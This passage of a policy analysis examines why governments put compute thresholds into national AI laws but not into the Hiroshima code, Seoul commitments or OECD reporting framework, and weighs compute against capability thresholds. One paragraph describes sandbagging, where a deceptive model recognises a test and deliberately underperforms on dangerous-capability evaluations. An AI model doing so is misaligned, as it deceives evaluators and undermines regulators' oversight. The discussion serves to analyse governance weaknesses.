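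According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network plans more guidance, particularly on AI agents. But the first document leaves out several methods that a capability threshold would probably need, including expert assessments of specialised skills and studies of how much a model helps people with a task. It also excludes the interpretation of results, so two institutes could follow every step, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model was dangerous.

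## Is training compute too poor a measure of risk for these commitments?

Companies agreed in Seoul to set a limit for intolerable risk, and training compute is too crude to serve as that limit. The technical case against using compute to decide who the joint texts cover is weaker, because the wording the drafters chose instead has some of the same faults.

Much of the case against compute thresholds comes from two texts published in July 2024. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) calls the existing thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail. Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, turned her essay into advice for policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). The two texts are not independent, because Hooker headed Cohere's research arm, Cohere For AI.

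### From operations to harm

Heim and Koessler link training compute to risk through a chain of three correlations. Models trained with more compute tend to have lower loss (a measure of their errors in predicting text), models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose greater risk.

None of these three correlations is perfect, and the errors accumulate, so the link between compute and risk can be weak even if each correlation is fairly strong. Suppose, for illustration, that each correlation were 0.8, where 1 is perfect, and the errors at each step were unrelated. The correlation between compute and risk would then be 0.8 x 0.8 x 0.8, or about 0.51, and compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

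Researchers know most about the first link, which they describe with scaling laws that developers use to plan training runs. Hooker objects that these laws predict loss, whereas a regulator needs to know what a model will be able to do. The ability to write code has improved fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other abilities improve erratically or seem to appear suddenly. Many of the published laws also rest on fewer than 100 models. Nobody could show from this evidence that danger begins at 10^25 operations rather than 10^24, and Hooker complains that neither the EU nor the United States justified its figure.

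She also gives examples of small models that outperform much larger ones. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, easily beats Falcon, which has 180 billion. Aya 23, also with 8 billion, beats the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. On one public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

These examples compare parameters, though, and a compute threshold counts operations. By the formula C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 x 10^23 operations. Training a model with 176 billion parameters on only about 680 billion tokens takes the same amount. A small model that beats a large one may therefore have used just as much compute, so the examples are a stronger argument against counting parameters than against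 counting operations.

Whether a model's capabilities lead to harm depends heavily on circumstances. Cohere compares measuring AI risk by compute to measuring the danger of electricity by wattage, which is the same in a refrigerator and in a dangling live wire. A language model that searches a historical archive may have had the same training as one that summarises patients' notes in a hospital. Hooker points out that two models can also have the same total training compute when only one has had safety training.

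Compute is least reliable as a measure of risk for specialised models. The former American order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A model called xTrimoPGLM used about six times that much, yet according to Hooker it does not appear to be clearly more dangerous than its predecessors. By contrast, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins and has changed parts of biochemistry, needed only a few weeks of training on 16 of Google's AI chips.

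Cohere has commercial interests on both sides of this debate. Two of the small models that the primer praises, Aya 23 and the 35-billion-parameter Command R, are its own. Command R would have needed about 48 trillion tokens of training data to reach 10^25 operations, so it was probably well below the EU's threshold. A company whose models fall below a compute threshold benefits from it, and Cohere's argument that capable small models escape scrutiny would bring more scrutiny to models like its own. But Cohere also makes multilingual models, and the primer objects that thresholds penalise these because they need extra compute for each language.

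### How fast a threshold loses its meaning

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that once required C operations requires C / g^t after t years. The table shows this decline for a capability that requires 10^26 operations today.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Cost after one year | After two years | After three years | Falls below 10^25 after |
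|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3.3 x 10^25 | 1.1 x 10^25 | 3.7 x 10^24 | 25 months |
| 6x | 1.7 x 10^25 | 2.8 x 10^24 | 4.6 x 10^23 | 15 months |
| 60x | 1.7 x 10^24 | 2.8 x 10^22 | 4.6 x 10^20 | 7 months |

At either of the first two rates, if a model would have exceeded the American threshold, an equally capable model trained three years later would fall below the European one.

*The Closing Window* (2026) cites published estimates that the compute needed to train a given model falls between threefold and sixtyfold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the threefold figure. At that rate, a model that required 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would have required about 1,000 in 2024.

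The sixfold figure is the central estimate of Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They first combined 1,324 test results, from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, into a single capability score for each model. They then assumed that

capability = k x ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b reflects the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they compared models that Meta had trained with the same methods on different amounts of compute, which gave an average of 0.168. With k fixed, they could calculate b for every other model, and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. The compute needed for a given score therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

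By the same numbers, a tenfold increase in compute adds only 0.168 x ln(10), or about 0.39, to a model's capability score. Better algorithms add about 0.3 a year, so the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds equals about fifteen months of algorithmic progress.

The sixfold estimate is still very uncertain. The value of k comes from three families of four models each. Two families imply gains of fourfold and fivefold a year, and the third implies twentyfold. The full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold.

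The rate of algorithmic progress may also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many measured gains appear only because developers keep training with more compute, so a laboratory with a small budget may gain much less from the same innovations. Ho and colleagues also suspect that progress could be faster at 10^25 operations than at 10^21, but lack the data to test this. If progress is faster in larger runs, thresholds near the frontier become outdated quickly, while small groups take longer to gain dangerous capabilities.

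That would delay the point at which *The Closing Window* expects compute-based governance to fail, for instance because somebody could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer chip. The highest estimate, sixtyfold a year, puts that point implausibly early. After three years at that rate, a training run that once took 10^26 operations would take one A100 chip less than three weeks at full speed. This is a good reason not to extrapolate the estimate very far.

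The price of computing also falls by a factor of about 1.3 a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that the computing for a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million. If prices fell at that rate and efficiency improved threefold each year, the same capability would cost about $1.2 million three years later. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, it would cost about $150,000.

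*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median projections of 165 models above 10^25 operations and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. In 2024, Cohere had complained that the thresholds covered almost nothing. Over time, a fixed threshold can thus miss efficient new models with dangerous abilities while covering large ones that have become ordinary.

Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms are a reason both to lower a threshold, so that it still covers models with the same capability, and to raise it, because smaller developers will otherwise face duties meant for the largest. They add that a threshold should fall no faster than algorithmic efficiency improves. It could fall more slowly if, for example, better defences against cyberattacks made a given level of hacking ability less dangerous.

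One proposed remedy is to state the threshold in effective compute, for example as 10^25 operations at 2023 training efficiency. But someone has to choose the rate at which efficiency is assumed to improve. By 2026, the adjusted threshold would be 3.7 x 10^23 operations if efficiency improved threefold a year, and 4.6 x 10^22 if it improved sixfold. The lower threshold would cover models trained with an eighth as much compute, and the evidence isn't strong enough to show which rate is right.

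### What the training total misses

A developer can also gain capability in ways that add little or nothing to a model's training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses three of these: distillation, fine-tuning and computation at the time of use.

In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the answers of a large "teacher". Suppose a company trains a teacher with 2 x 10^26 operations and a student with 2 x 10^24. The student is below both thresholds, though it may have much of the teacher's ability. A law that regulates developers would still cover this company because of its teacher, but it could miss another company that trains a student on answers from a teacher it doesn't own. Countries could count some of the teacher's computation towards the student's total, but they would have to agree on how much.

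Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their efficiency estimate because the extra computation behind them could distort it. For a developer with a good teacher model to distill from, the compute needed for a given capability may therefore be falling by more than a factor of six each year.

Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation of the original training run, so anyone who can download a model's parameters can adapt it to a new purpose without noticeably changing its total training compute.

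Training compute doesn't include the computation used to run a model after training. A simple way to use more computation at that stage is to ask the model the same question many times and keep the best answer. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of writing a working exploit for a software flaw. In 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 - 0.95^100, or more than 99%, and an attacker can run the attempts to find out which one worked. For the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, generating 100 answers of 1,000 tokens each would take about 8 x 10^16 operations, or about two billionths of the number used to train it.

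Hooker adds that users can paste whole books into some models' input. Someone could supply sensitive biological information that the developer had kept out of the training data, without changing the model's training compute.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have made computation at the time of use much more important. In Ho and colleagues' data, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. OpenAI's o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models, scored 2.47 on their scale, well above GPT-4.5 at 2.09. OpenAI doesn't publish the training compute of either, so the comparison only suggests that a better model can need less training compute. More directly, Ho and colleagues estimate that with a fixed amount of compute, better algorithms alone would raise capability by about 0.3 a year, more than half of the 0.55 by which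 the frontier advanced.

In 2024 Heim and Koessler doubted that improvements after the main training run would let a model match those several generations ahead. They cited an estimate that such improvements were worth 5 to 20 times more training compute, and suggested that regulators could set thresholds about ten times lower to leave a margin. They also expected the link between compute and risk to weaken only gradually, which looks less certain since the rise of reasoning models. Ho and colleagues found that frontier progress nearly doubled in speed from about April 2024, but reasoning models became widespread several months later, so they can't be the whole explanation.

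### The case for a crude filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this, but reply that a filter only has to be roughly right, as long as it is easy to apply early and hard to dispute. Heim and Koessler criticise Hooker for neglecting the purpose of compute thresholds.

Training compute can be estimated before training starts, early enough to protect the model from theft or plan safety tests. Outsiders can check the total afterwards without seeing the model's design. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses and for how long, because they bill for it. Compute also indicates how much money a developer has, so a threshold can spare universities and small firms. (Heim co-wrote the article with three people from the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, so it isn't an independent second opinion.)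 Hooker concedes some of these advantages, and also that a count of operations doesn't depend on the brand of chip.

Heim and Koessler propose that more burdensome duties should rest on better measures of risk. They would let a crude measure trigger a notification or a round of tests, but would require a better one for a burdensome or permanent restriction. They cite the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose ecological risk assessments begin by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. If it does, the agency carries out a fuller study, which may find nothing wrong.

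A compute threshold can include harmless models and exclude dangerous ones, but the EU has a remedy for both errors. The developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations can try to show that it poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can individually designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

The first remedy is more convincing because a developer whose model is above the threshold knows that it has to act. The Commission has to notice a small model before it can designate it, and the filter was meant to save it from examining every small model. As efficiency improves, a growing number of dangerous models could fall below the threshold and never reach the second stage. The case for a compute filter therefore depends on someone revising the threshold or watching for exceptions.

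Both sides agree that compute alone can't show how dangerous a model is, but they disagree on whether a fixed compute threshold is a good enough place to start. Hooker would prefer a threshold that adjusts automatically, such as one covering the top 5 to 10% of models on an index of several measures. She cites the EU's poverty line as a precedent, which is 60% of the median income and rises with wages.

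### How the arguments apply to the joint texts

Suppose a signatory of the Seoul commitments had declared in 2024 that any model trained with more than 10^26 operations posed an intolerable risk. If efficiency tripled each year, by 2027 it could build a model with the same abilities using 3.7 x 10^24 operations, far below its limit. The limit would also forbid a larger model that tests had shown to be harmless. All the objections to compute as a measure of risk apply fully to this use. The argument that compute works as a first filter does not answer them, because here the limit alone would determine whether a model's risk was intolerable. There were therefore good technical reasons to leave compute out of the factors listed in Seoul.

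Algorithmic progress, the most damaging objection to a compute threshold, is no reason to prefer the drafters' wording for defining who is covered. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would miss the same 2027 model, but the relative definitions in the Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima code would probably miss it too, because the frontier would have advanced by then.

A definition in words has an advantage over a compute threshold for distilled and reasoning models. Under the Seoul definition, a small model that matches the best in the world is frontier AI, however little compute it took. But a company can dispute whether its model matches the best, while comparing a compute figure with a numerical threshold leaves no room for dispute.

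The Seoul drafters could have added a compute threshold to their capability-based definition with one more sentence. The EU's law, adopted three weeks after the Seoul summit, uses both. In almost the same words as the companies' definition, it covers models with capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It then presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities unless its developer shows otherwise.

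Hooker's alternative, a threshold at the top 5 or 10% of models, is closer to what the signatories wrote. Both definitions are relative, though Hooker's adds a calculation, and both stop covering a dangerous model once enough better ones exist. Hooker's threshold would also require test results from developers across the industry just to establish which of them had to do more.

None of this shows that technical doubts caused the omissions. Hooker and Cohere published nine months after the Hiroshima code and two months after the Seoul commitments, so the drafters can't have relied on these texts, though they may have heard the arguments elsewhere. Cohere had signed the Seoul commitments, and its primer quotes the one on intolerable risk in a footnote. But the primer excludes other kinds of threshold from its scope, so it doesn't explain why that commitment contains no compute figure.

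Hooker argues that any fixed threshold in national or international governance should rest on scientific consensus. By that standard, a joint threshold would have been premature in 2024. The EU's threshold would have been premature too, but the EU still adopted it.

### Do capability thresholds escape the same problems?

Capability thresholds avoid the first two links of the chain because tests directly measure what a model can do. Better algorithms can't make them outdated the way they do compute figures, but capability thresholds have other problems.

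| | Compute threshold | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Developer can calculate it from the plan | Only an unreliable forecast |
| Distillation and computation at use | May miss the added capability | Captures it if testers use the same methods |
| Setting in which people use the model | Ignores it | Mostly ignores it |
| Checks by outsiders | Possible from records of chip use | Require access to the model |
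| Ways to understate the result | Leaving operations out of the count | Easy tests, weak prompts or deliberate underperformance |

A model's score depends on the tester's instructions, and a high score may reflect memory more than ability if the questions were in the training data. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which the ranking of models changed drastically with the choice of tests. Mathematics alone has several competing benchmarks, and results from specialists who look for weaknesses by hand are even harder to compare.

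The most serious difficulty is showing that a model lacks an ability. A model that helps a tester design a pathogen clearly has the ability, but when a model doesn't help, the tester may just not have found the right approach. Better prompts or tools may also bring out the ability a year after release. A developer may therefore honestly report that its model has no dangerous capabilities and be mistaken.

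Combining many tests reduces some of this noise but doesn't remove it. Ho and colleagues' single score predicts most benchmark results well, but it overestimates some models on coding tests and underestimates others. Errors in the underlying tests also affect the score. A general score would be a reasonable way to identify frontier models, but it couldn't show whether one of them can help make a weapon.

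Companies and models could also cheat on tests. A company could choose tests that it expects its model to fail, and Heim and Koessler warn that a deceptive model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To underperform only on tests, the model would have to recognise that it was being tested, for instance because the questions resembled published benchmarks or the files in its environment looked artificial. Testers can make their tests more realistic, but a test for help with biological weapons becomes dangerous itself if it is too realistic.

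A model can't hide its training compute by deliberately underperforming on a test, because the operations have already taken place and the cloud company has billed for them. Compute is therefore modestly useful even where capability thresholds determine which safeguards a model needs. If a model trained with 10^27 operations scores no better on a test of dangerous abilities than one trained with 10^25, the developer may have made it safer, or the test may have failed to detect what it can do. A regulator that knows both compute totals at least has a reason to ask for another test.

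## Why did governments put numbers into their own laws but not into joint commitments?

A legislature has to decide in advance which companies a law binds, while companies join a voluntary commitment by signing it. Of the four main explanations for the lack of a numerical threshold in the joint commitments, this difference has the most evidence behind it. It explains why the drafters could leave out a compute threshold, but not why they chose to.

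The final texts, the OECD's published accounts of its work and industry groups' statements about that work do not mention a rejected proposal to put a figure in a joint text. Drafts or negotiators' notes might, but governments seldom publish those. The evidence is therefore mostly dates, wording and what the same governments did at home.

### The figures in law

| Jurisdiction | Threshold | Adopted | Status | What it triggers |
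|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (executive order) | Above 10^26 | 30 October 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 | Reports to the federal government, including results of safety tests |
| European Union (AI Act) | Above 10^25 | Agreed December 2023, in force 1 August 2024 | Duties apply since 2 August 2025 | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
| South Korea (decree under the AI Basic Act) | 10^26, alongside other criteria | January 2026 | Reported in force since 22 January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year | Risk assessment and risk management |
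| California (SB 53) | Above 10^26 | 29 September 2025 | Enacted; first official review of the definition due by 1 January 2027 | Transparency and incident reports; safety frameworks from large companies |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Above 10^26 | 19 December 2025, amended in 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Much the same, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Above 10^26 | July 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 | Much the same, plus a yearly independent audit |
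| United Kingdom | None | | No frontier AI law | |
| Japan | None | | A 2025 law, mainly on promoting AI | |

The American threshold was provisional. In his executive order, President Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to define within 90 days which models developers had to report on, and a threshold of 10^26 operations applied until the Secretary did so, as Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) explain in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. They found no known model above that threshold at the end of 2024, when around 20 appeared to be above the EU's threshold. President Trump revoked the order a few weeks later, so the American threshold may never have applied to any model.

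The dates for the EU come from *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, which Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) wrote for the European Commission's research service. The Commission can change the EU's figure without a new law as technology develops.

Sources differ slightly on South Korea's threshold. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) describes a ministry notice on the draft decree that covers systems trained with at least 10^26 operations. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, gives the threshold as more than 10^26, a difference that would matter only for a system trained with exactly 10^26 operations. The guide lists two further criteria: state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights.

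The sources disagree more seriously about whether the rule survived. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* reports that the decree signed on 21 January 2026 left out the safety provisions announced during drafting. But four weeks earlier, Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, reported that the ministry would finalise the decree largely as drafted, and the American guide describes the threshold as law. The figure is probably in force, but only the text of the decree can confirm this.

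The three American states use the same figure and most of the same wording. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Biden's officials had used that phrase, and it also appears in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. All three states put heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

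Illinois went further by requiring independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). That duty starts a year after the rest of the law, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes. (Skadden dates the governor's signature to 6 July and Latham & Watkins to 7 July.)

Pistillo and Villalobos thought a planned British bill on frontier AI might include a compute threshold, but the UK government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 lists no such bill. Japan's 2025 law contains no compute threshold either. Japan had no national threshold to propose when it led the G7's work on the Hiroshima code, nor did the UK or South Korea when they hosted the Seoul summit.

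### Three governments that did both

California, New York and Illinois were not parties to the joint texts, so the contradiction between having numerical thresholds in domestic rules and leaving them out of joint commitments applies only to the United States, the EU and South Korea. The table shows which thresholds existed when each joint text appeared.

| Joint text | Compute thresholds at the time |
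|---|---|
| Hiroshima code, 30 October 2023 | US 10^26, issued the same day |
| Seoul commitments and ministerial statement, 21 and 22 May 2024 | US 10^26; EU 10^25, agreed but not yet in force |
| Reporting framework version 1, settled in late 2024, launched 7 February 2025 | EU 10^25; US 10^26 until January 2025 |
| Reporting framework version 2.0, 28 May 2026 | EU 10^25; South Korea, California and New York 10^26 |

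The EU is the best test of the explanations because it had already chosen a threshold when its representative joined the ministers' statement in Seoul. Its negotiators had agreed on the AI Act, including the figure of 10^25 floating-point operations, five months earlier. The EU had therefore heard the arguments against a compute threshold and decided to have one anyway, but it still endorsed a statement without one.

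The EU had little reason to press for a number in the joint commitments and some reason to avoid one. The AI Act applies to any company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU, whatever that company has pledged elsewhere, so the EU lost nothing when the joint text left compute out. If the Seoul governments had settled on 10^26, any developer with a model between that figure and the Act's 10^25 could have complained that the EU was out of line with a standard it had helped to write. There is no public evidence that European officials reasoned this way.

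South Korea went in the opposite order, hosting the summit in May 2024 and adopting its figure about 20 months later. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) quotes Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister in charge of AI policy, as saying the government was working from "the most basic level of global consensus". He more likely meant the general idea that the most powerful models need some safety duties than the figure itself, since the EU used a lower number and the US federal government had dropped 10^26 a year earlier.

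South Korea also chose a rule with very little immediate effect. In January 2026, its government believed that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met all the criteria. It planned to spend the grace period advising companies. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and only a company that ignores an order to correct a problem has to pay it.

Two of the three national thresholds covered no known model for at least some time after they were adopted. A government gives up very little by adopting such a number. A footnote setting a 10^26 threshold in the Seoul commitments would likewise have covered no known model at first, which makes it harder to believe that any number at all would have been too contentious for a voluntary text.

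### A law needs a boundary

New York's law shows why legislators want a number. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. If it fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A company facing these penalties needs to know before it starts training whether the law covers it, and a court needs to be able to tell whether the law applies.

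California's legislature came close to explaining in the statute why it chose a compute threshold. It told the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year, and listed what a good definition should do. The definition should, where possible, let developers tell before training or release whether the law will apply. It should also be simple to apply and let outsiders check the result. Training compute does well on all three criteria, while the Seoul definition, which compares a model with the most advanced ones on the market, does badly on them.

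California's legislature had also tried something closer to the Seoul approach and dropped it. A May 2024 draft of an earlier bill, SB 1047, covered models likely to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the final version instead covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. A developer could check both numbers against its own records without running a benchmark.

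SB 53 turns the main promise of the Seoul commitments into a legal duty, backed by fines. Large developers must publish a framework that describes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. As in Seoul, each company writes its own thresholds, but the legislature added numbers to other parts of the scheme when it made the promise enforceable. The law identifies frontier models by a threshold of 10^26 training operations instead of by comparison with the most advanced models. It also defines catastrophic risk partly in numbers, as a material contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or over $1 billion in property damage in a single incident.

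Laws on any subject tend to use numbers to set boundaries. Under South Korea's decree, a foreign AI company without an office in the country may need a local representative if it had total revenue of 1 trillion won in the previous year, AI-service revenue of 10 billion won, or an average of a million daily users. A company does not become riskier with its millionth user, but the ministry needed to tell companies where the duty starts.

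A voluntary commitment doesn't need a compute threshold to establish who it applies to, because its members identify themselves. Anyone can look up whether Samsung signed the Seoul commitments. But a signature doesn't settle which of a company's models the promises cover. Signatories need a boundary for that as much as regulated companies do, although they face no penalty for guessing wrong.

A text can contain a number without being binding. The OECD put four size bands into its voluntary form, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote compute triggers into policies that no law required. Conversely, Pistillo and Villalobos cite a March 2024 draft AI law by Chinese legal scholars that would cover models reaching "a certain level" of compute, parameters or use, but gives no figure.

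Because the joint texts were voluntary, they did not need a number, though they could have included one. No participant has publicly given this as the reason for leaving it out. The documents show that legislators wanted a boundary that companies could check in advance. The drafters of the pledges probably saw no need for one, but this is an inference.

Most of the legal thresholds also have an official or agency responsible for reviewing them, and this second difference between laws and pledges may matter more than the penalties. In the EU this is the Commission, in South Korea a ministry, and in California the Department of Technology. The American order gave the task to the Secretary of Commerce. In New York, a new office in the financial regulator must report every year from 2028 and recommend any changes to the law. The G7 has no such office for its texts, only a presidency that rotates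 every January. Compute thresholds lose their meaning quickly, so it would be awkward to put one in a text that no office is responsible for updating.

### The G7 finished before the legislators did

The G7 launched the Hiroshima process in May 2023 and announced its code of conduct on the day Biden issued his executive order on AI, before the EU had settled its AI Act. The order's compute threshold was therefore the only official one in any G7 jurisdiction, and it was new and provisional.

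The G7 also appears to have been in a hurry. That day, VentureBeat reported that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had urged developers to "sign and implement this Code of Conduct as soon as possible". Neither she nor the G7 mentioned thresholds, but leaving the number to legislators would have suited a group that wanted to publish quickly and regarded its code as provisional.

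Even if American officials had shared their figure in advance, Japan and the other governments would have had to endorse a number that the US government hadn't settled, while the EU was still negotiating the same question.

Timing is a good explanation only for the Hiroshima code. It doesn't explain Seoul, because by then the American threshold was almost seven months old and the EU's negotiators had agreed on theirs. It is an even weaker explanation for the OECD questionnaires. The G7 settled the first around the end of 2024, a year after the EU's agreement, and the second followed after South Korea, California and New York had all set thresholds. The G7 had called its code a living document, so if timing were the only problem, it should have been easy to fix in the two and a half years between the code and version 2.0.

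### Two figures, ten times apart

By the Seoul summit, anyone proposing a number would have had to say which one, and the two figures did different jobs.

Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny. By that standard, the EU's threshold was about right in late 2024, when around 20 models exceeded it, while the American threshold was set for the next generation of models. Crossing the EU's threshold also brought heavier duties than crossing the American one. A government can reasonably set a low threshold for one purpose and a high one for another, so the drafters in Seoul would have had to decide what theirs was for.

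So a dispute would have had real stakes, but no official has described one in public.

The texts contain one piece of evidence against this explanation. If governments had agreed that compute mattered and disagreed only on the amount, they could have listed it as a factor without a number, as the Chinese scholars did. Yet the lists of risk factors that the companies and ministers drew up in Seoul omit compute. Disagreement over whether to set the threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 doesn't explain that omission. Doubts about compute as a measure explain it better, because the lists concern risk, where the technical case against compute is strongest.

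The governments could also have written down both figures, or referred each company to the threshold in its home country's law. Diplomats often make compromises like these. The absence of any such compromise suggests that nobody pushed very hard for a number, although one government's refusal to discuss compute at all would probably have had the same result.

When California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, he asked in his veto message whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". Exactly a year later, SB 53 became law with the same 10^26 figure. Its duties are mostly about disclosure, which may have made a crude threshold easier to accept. The bills, drafts and veto message are all public, so anyone can follow the argument, but no comparable record is available for the joint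 texts.

Since then, the disagreement has narrowed without any international negotiation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois law applies to the same models as California's and New York's. With South Korea, that makes four jurisdictions at 10^26 in 2026, while the EU remains at 10^25. Legislators copied the revoked American figure from one another, and the three states also copied the sentence that contained it. If the choice between the two figures had been the main obstacle, agreement should have been easier by May 2026, but the OECD still didn't ask about compute. However, the EU still uses a different figure, and the three states don't represent the United States in the G7.

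### Room for everyone, and for industry

It is well documented, at least for the Hiroshima code and the OECD's questionnaire, that the organisers wanted wide participation, and a compute threshold for taking part would have worked against that.

A drafter in Seoul who cared only about the number of signatures might well have preferred a high compute threshold. The threshold would have determined which models the promises covered, and any company could still have signed. If it had been set at 10^26 operations, a small developer could have joined, shared in the publicity and had no model to assess for years. Under the vaguer comparison with "the most advanced models", such a company has more to do, at least on paper.

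A less flattering version of the participation argument is that the companies themselves kept the number out. They had the opportunity, since they were the parties to the Seoul commitments and helped shape the OECD's questionnaire. Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025) says that leading AI developers "informed" the OECD's work on it. Business at OECD, which represents business in the organisation's discussions, welcomed the result as a promising tool, stressed that companies would use it at their own discretion, and asked for rules that work together across borders.

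Business at OECD's statement does not mention any kind of threshold. This is a little surprising, because a single figure for all countries would help companies that have to follow several sets of rules. The group may not have wanted a number, or may have thought a statement on a questionnaire was the wrong place to ask for one.

ACT | The App Association, which represents small technology companies, had a better opportunity to comment, because the OECD's consultation on risk thresholds included a question about compute. Its one-page reply referred the OECD to the association's general policy principles and to a paper on who should be responsible for what in health-care AI. The reply took no position on compute, thresholds or any specific figure.

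The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the largest American developers, says in an undated brief, *Measuring Training Compute*, that it would be preferable to move towards thresholds based on capabilities. Until those are ready, the Forum accepts compute as a useful proxy that could be one of several triggers for testing a model directly. This is close to what Heim and Koessler recommend. The brief addresses safety proposals in general and doesn't mention the G7, the OECD or the Seoul summit.

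Most of the brief is about how to count, and here the companies' interests are easier to see. The Forum would leave out training branches that a developer discards, and also recomputation, in which a computer repeats part of a calculation because it didn't have room to store the result. Its argument is that repeating a calculation adds nothing to the model's abilities. That is true, but the rule can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. In the formula C = 6ND, processing the data accounts for 2 of the 6 operations per parameter and token. If a developer repeats all of that step once, the chips perform 8 operations instead. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 7.5 trillion tokens:

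without recomputation: 6 x (2 x 10^11) x (7.5 x 10^12) = 9 x 10^24 FLOP

with recomputation: 8 x (2 x 10^11) x (7.5 x 10^12) = 1.2 x 10^25 FLOP

The first total is below the EU's threshold and the second is above it. A trade body that argues over such details expects compute thresholds to exist and wants to influence them.

These three documents are a small sample, and companies can tell negotiators things they don't publish. The public record indicates that developers had access to the OECD's drafting process and had reasons to prefer flexible wording. It remains a guess that they used this access to keep a compute threshold out.

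### What the American change of course can explain

In January 2025, the US president cancelled the federal compute threshold, leaving the country without one. The G7 works by consensus, so an unwilling American government could have blocked a numerical threshold on its own. That February, it refused to sign the Paris summit's statement, which was far milder than a numerical threshold.

The change from Biden to Trump can explain only part of this, because most of the texts were settled before it. The G7 wrote the Hiroshima code under Biden, and the Seoul texts also date from his term. Version 1 of the OECD's questionnaire came out less than three weeks after Trump took office, but the G7 had agreed on it around the end of 2024. The change could therefore help explain only the later texts, which are the Paris statement, the New Delhi declaration and version 2.0 of the questionnaire. It may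 also have ended any remaining chance that the Seoul ministers would agree on joint thresholds, though they had made little visible progress before then.

Since then, the White House has mostly fought over who may regulate AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists three measures, none of which is a statute: a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, a March 2026 legislative framework, and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission.

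The administration also helped stop a Utah bill with the same two cut-offs as California's law, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. In a February 2026 letter, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), it said it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. In the quoted passage, it did not object to the compute threshold itself.

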